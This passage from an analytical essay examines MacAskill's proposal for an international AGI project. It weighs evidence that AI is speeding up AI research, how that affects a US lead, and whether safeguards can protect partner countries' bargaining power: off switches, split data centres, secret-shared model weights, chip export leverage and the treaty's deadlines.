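Formally, a growing lead would belong to the whole project, because the project would own its models. But a member's bargaining power depends on how it would do if the project broke up. Under MacAskill's plan, members would stop training the largest models on their own, so the partners would stop trying to catch up with the United States. The United States would host half the project's computing power, and probably the company that built the models. By contrast, Intelsat's members were free to gain experience with satellites of their own, and France and West Germany did.

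### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

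The exact figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and the figure falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

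A doubling would mean that AI is helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding new methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI increases only the labour, then

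speed-up in finding methods = √(increase in research labour)

so labour has to increase four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's guess for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

OpenAI's models also show a jump. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of how well its models predict unseen text before the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

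Two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong doubt that AI caused these jumps. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which looks more like Anthropic catching up on a known technique than like a feedback loop. *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes OpenAI's jump to two years of ordinary research that produced results all at once, after the company had long failed to scale up this stage of training.

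Both explanations fit the public data. But METR's view that AI is the main cause rests on evidence that neither writer has seen, and jumps of the kind the two writers describe should fade within about a year, so they will be easy to test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) agree with METR. They expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the best human researchers working without AI.

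### Does faster research mean a longer lead?

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both double their pace. If the follower stays six months behind, the gap in ability doubles, because six months now contain a year of progress at the old rate. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap grows within a year from six months of progress at the old rate to eighteen months.

Followers can speed up too, since the best downloadable models are only months behind and can help with research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Anyone who learns these more efficient methods can reproduce existing abilities with less computing power. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of how far downloadable models trail cover general abilities early in the year and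 cyber tasks in October, so they do not show whether the gap is growing. They also leave out the stronger models the leading companies keep for themselves.

Gains in efficiency also weaken the promise members would make not to train large models outside the project. MacAskill's limit is 10²⁷ operations, and he considers a world in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year. A training run of 10²² operations would then achieve what previously took 10²⁷, and a single H100 chip could finish it in about four months at full speed. The project could lower its limit, but inspectors could not find every H100 to enforce it.

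Other measures also have gaps. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on prediction error. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that this measure does not capture later training, in which models learn from trial and reward. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same prediction error but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

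### Firm rights now or a renegotiation later

An example with invented figures shows how a growing American lead affects the bargain. Suppose the project will produce 100 units of value before a renegotiation and 300 after it. A partner can take a fixed 8 percent throughout, or 5 percent now and a renegotiated share later. That later share would be 15 percent if the American lead has shrunk and 2 percent if it has grown.

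| What the partner receives | Lead shrinks | Lead grows |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | 5 + 45 = 50 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Firm rights that hold | 8 + 24 = 32 | 8 + 24 = 32 |
| Firm rights that a stronger leader ignores | 8 + 24 = 32 | 8 + 6 = 14 |

If the rights hold, the partner should wait only if it thinks the chance of a shrinking lead, *p*, is high enough:

50*p* + 11(1 − *p*) > 32

which means above about 54 percent. The Europeans of 1964 would have waited, and they did.

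Unlike its partners, a leader that expects to get stronger benefits from offering to renegotiate later instead of granting firm rights, because it gives up less. Partners should therefore be suspicious if it readily offers to renegotiate.

The main difficulty is in the last row, where a stronger leader can ignore the partner's rights. Those rights then add only 3 units in the case where the partner most needs them, so firm rights are the better choice only if the partner is at least 86 percent sure that the lead will grow. The United States has changed its mind about such commitments before. In 1984, it opened Intelsat's market to competitors despite the other members' unanimous vote against doing so. MacAskill therefore proposes physical safeguards, but Forethought's note describes them only briefly and gives no evidence that they would work.

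### Split data centres and off switches

Putting half of the computing power outside the United States would stop the American government from seizing all of it. But this would restrain the government only if the half left in the country were not enough to carry on alone. In Intelsat, each country controlled its own end of a telephone link, and one end was useless without the other. Data centres in the United States would still work without the ones abroad. The government could also replace the lost computing power with that of American companies, since most of the world's large AI clusters are on US territory.

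The off switches, which the leaders of every founding member could use, are meant to be used if the United States takes over the data centres after AGI arrives. They would work only if American engineers could not disconnect a switch in a building they control, and if a partner noticed the takeover before anyone copied the models to other machines.

Nine sets of switches also create nine ways for something to go wrong. If each founder had a 1 percent chance every year of triggering a shutdown through a mistake or a hack, the chance of at least one within five years would be

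1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36 percent

MacAskill concedes in a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". The footnote includes a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would find that easier to accept because its chips would survive, but for the same reason the arrangement would restrain it less. A partner would also have to destroy its own investment to exercise this power.

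### Dividing the model weights

MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) consented. He suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method of splitting a secret such as an encryption key.

For example, suppose the secret is 7, hidden in the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and three people each get one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7 where *x* is zero. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any value where *x* is zero. Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. To require six people, they use a curve that takes six points to determine.

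With nine founders, the rule would have these results:

| Founders who agree | Number | Can they unlock the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 1 | No |
| The Five Eyes | 5 | No |
| The Five Eyes and the Netherlands | 6 | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 8 | Yes |

The last row might be hard to get through Congress, since America's partners could unlock the models against its wishes.

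The mathematics is sound, and companies already use it to protect ordinary keys, but it protects weights only in storage. A chip needs the weights in usable form to run the model, so once the founders have approved a model, whoever operates the machines may be able to copy it. Preventing that would take hardware that keeps its contents secret from the data center's owners. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

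The United States could also train a replacement, if it kept the engineers and their methods. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. With half the computing power, a similar run would take six to eight months. Divided weights would therefore give the partners some time to respond, which could be valuable, but would not keep the United States from building AGI alone.

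### Could chip suppliers enforce the terms?

The Netherlands could stop exporting chip-making machines if the United States broke the agreement. MacAskill also suggests suppliers might promise to sell their most advanced chips only to the project, so a member that left would lose its supply. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, would have to agree to this even though it would not be a founder.

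This threat depends on the leader still needing new chips. The leader would keep the chips it already had, so a cut-off would slow it but not stop it. By Cotra's formula, a tenfold increase in research labour would speed up the search for new methods about 3.2 times, even if computing power for experiments stayed the same.

Withholding supplies is the only one of these safeguards with a track record. American export controls have kept Chinese chips years behind, while American limits on satellite launches gave Europe a reason to build Ariane. Both took years to have much effect, which would be too slow against a country whose AI was improving from month to month.

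### Theft and leaks

Anyone with enough chips can run stolen model weights, whereas using stolen plans for Early Bird would have required a factory and a rocket. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

Encrypting the weights does not protect the recipe for training the model, which engineers carry in their heads and notes. A joint project would have data centres in several countries and staff from at least nine, which would give spies more targets. MacAskill proposes very strong security, plus a share of the profits for countries outside the project so that they have less reason to steal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that security could still fail. It recommends a special division to prepare plans for stolen weights,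 a rival's AGI and attempts to seize power from inside the project.

Keeping the models secure also conflicts with protecting partners from the leader. A partner would be safest from exclusion if it had a complete working copy of the models in its own country, because nobody could take it back, but every extra copy is another target for theft. MacAskill lists selling weights to China among the threats that other democracies with their own AI might make to get Washington to negotiate, and a member that felt cheated could make the same threat after joining.

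### The deadline for permanent terms

The draft treaty requires permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The 2045 date would matter only if AGI arrived after 2040. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happened and counted as AGI, permanent terms would be due by the end of 2032.

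Even if AI progress only stayed at twice its old rate, five years would bring as much progress as ten years did before, and the partners would negotiate after that. MacAskill wants to wait so that major decisions aren't locked in before anyone knows what AGI is like. But the partners would have more bargaining power before AGI, while the United States still needed their chips and machines.

Members might also disagree about when AGI had arrived. Anthropic's safety policy has a much narrower threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment the same week and thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk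 Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold at the time.

If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. The draft does not list choosing this committee among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently pick the members with its 52 percent of the votes. It would have a reason to prefer members who were cautious about declaring AGI, because the five years would not begin until the committee did so.
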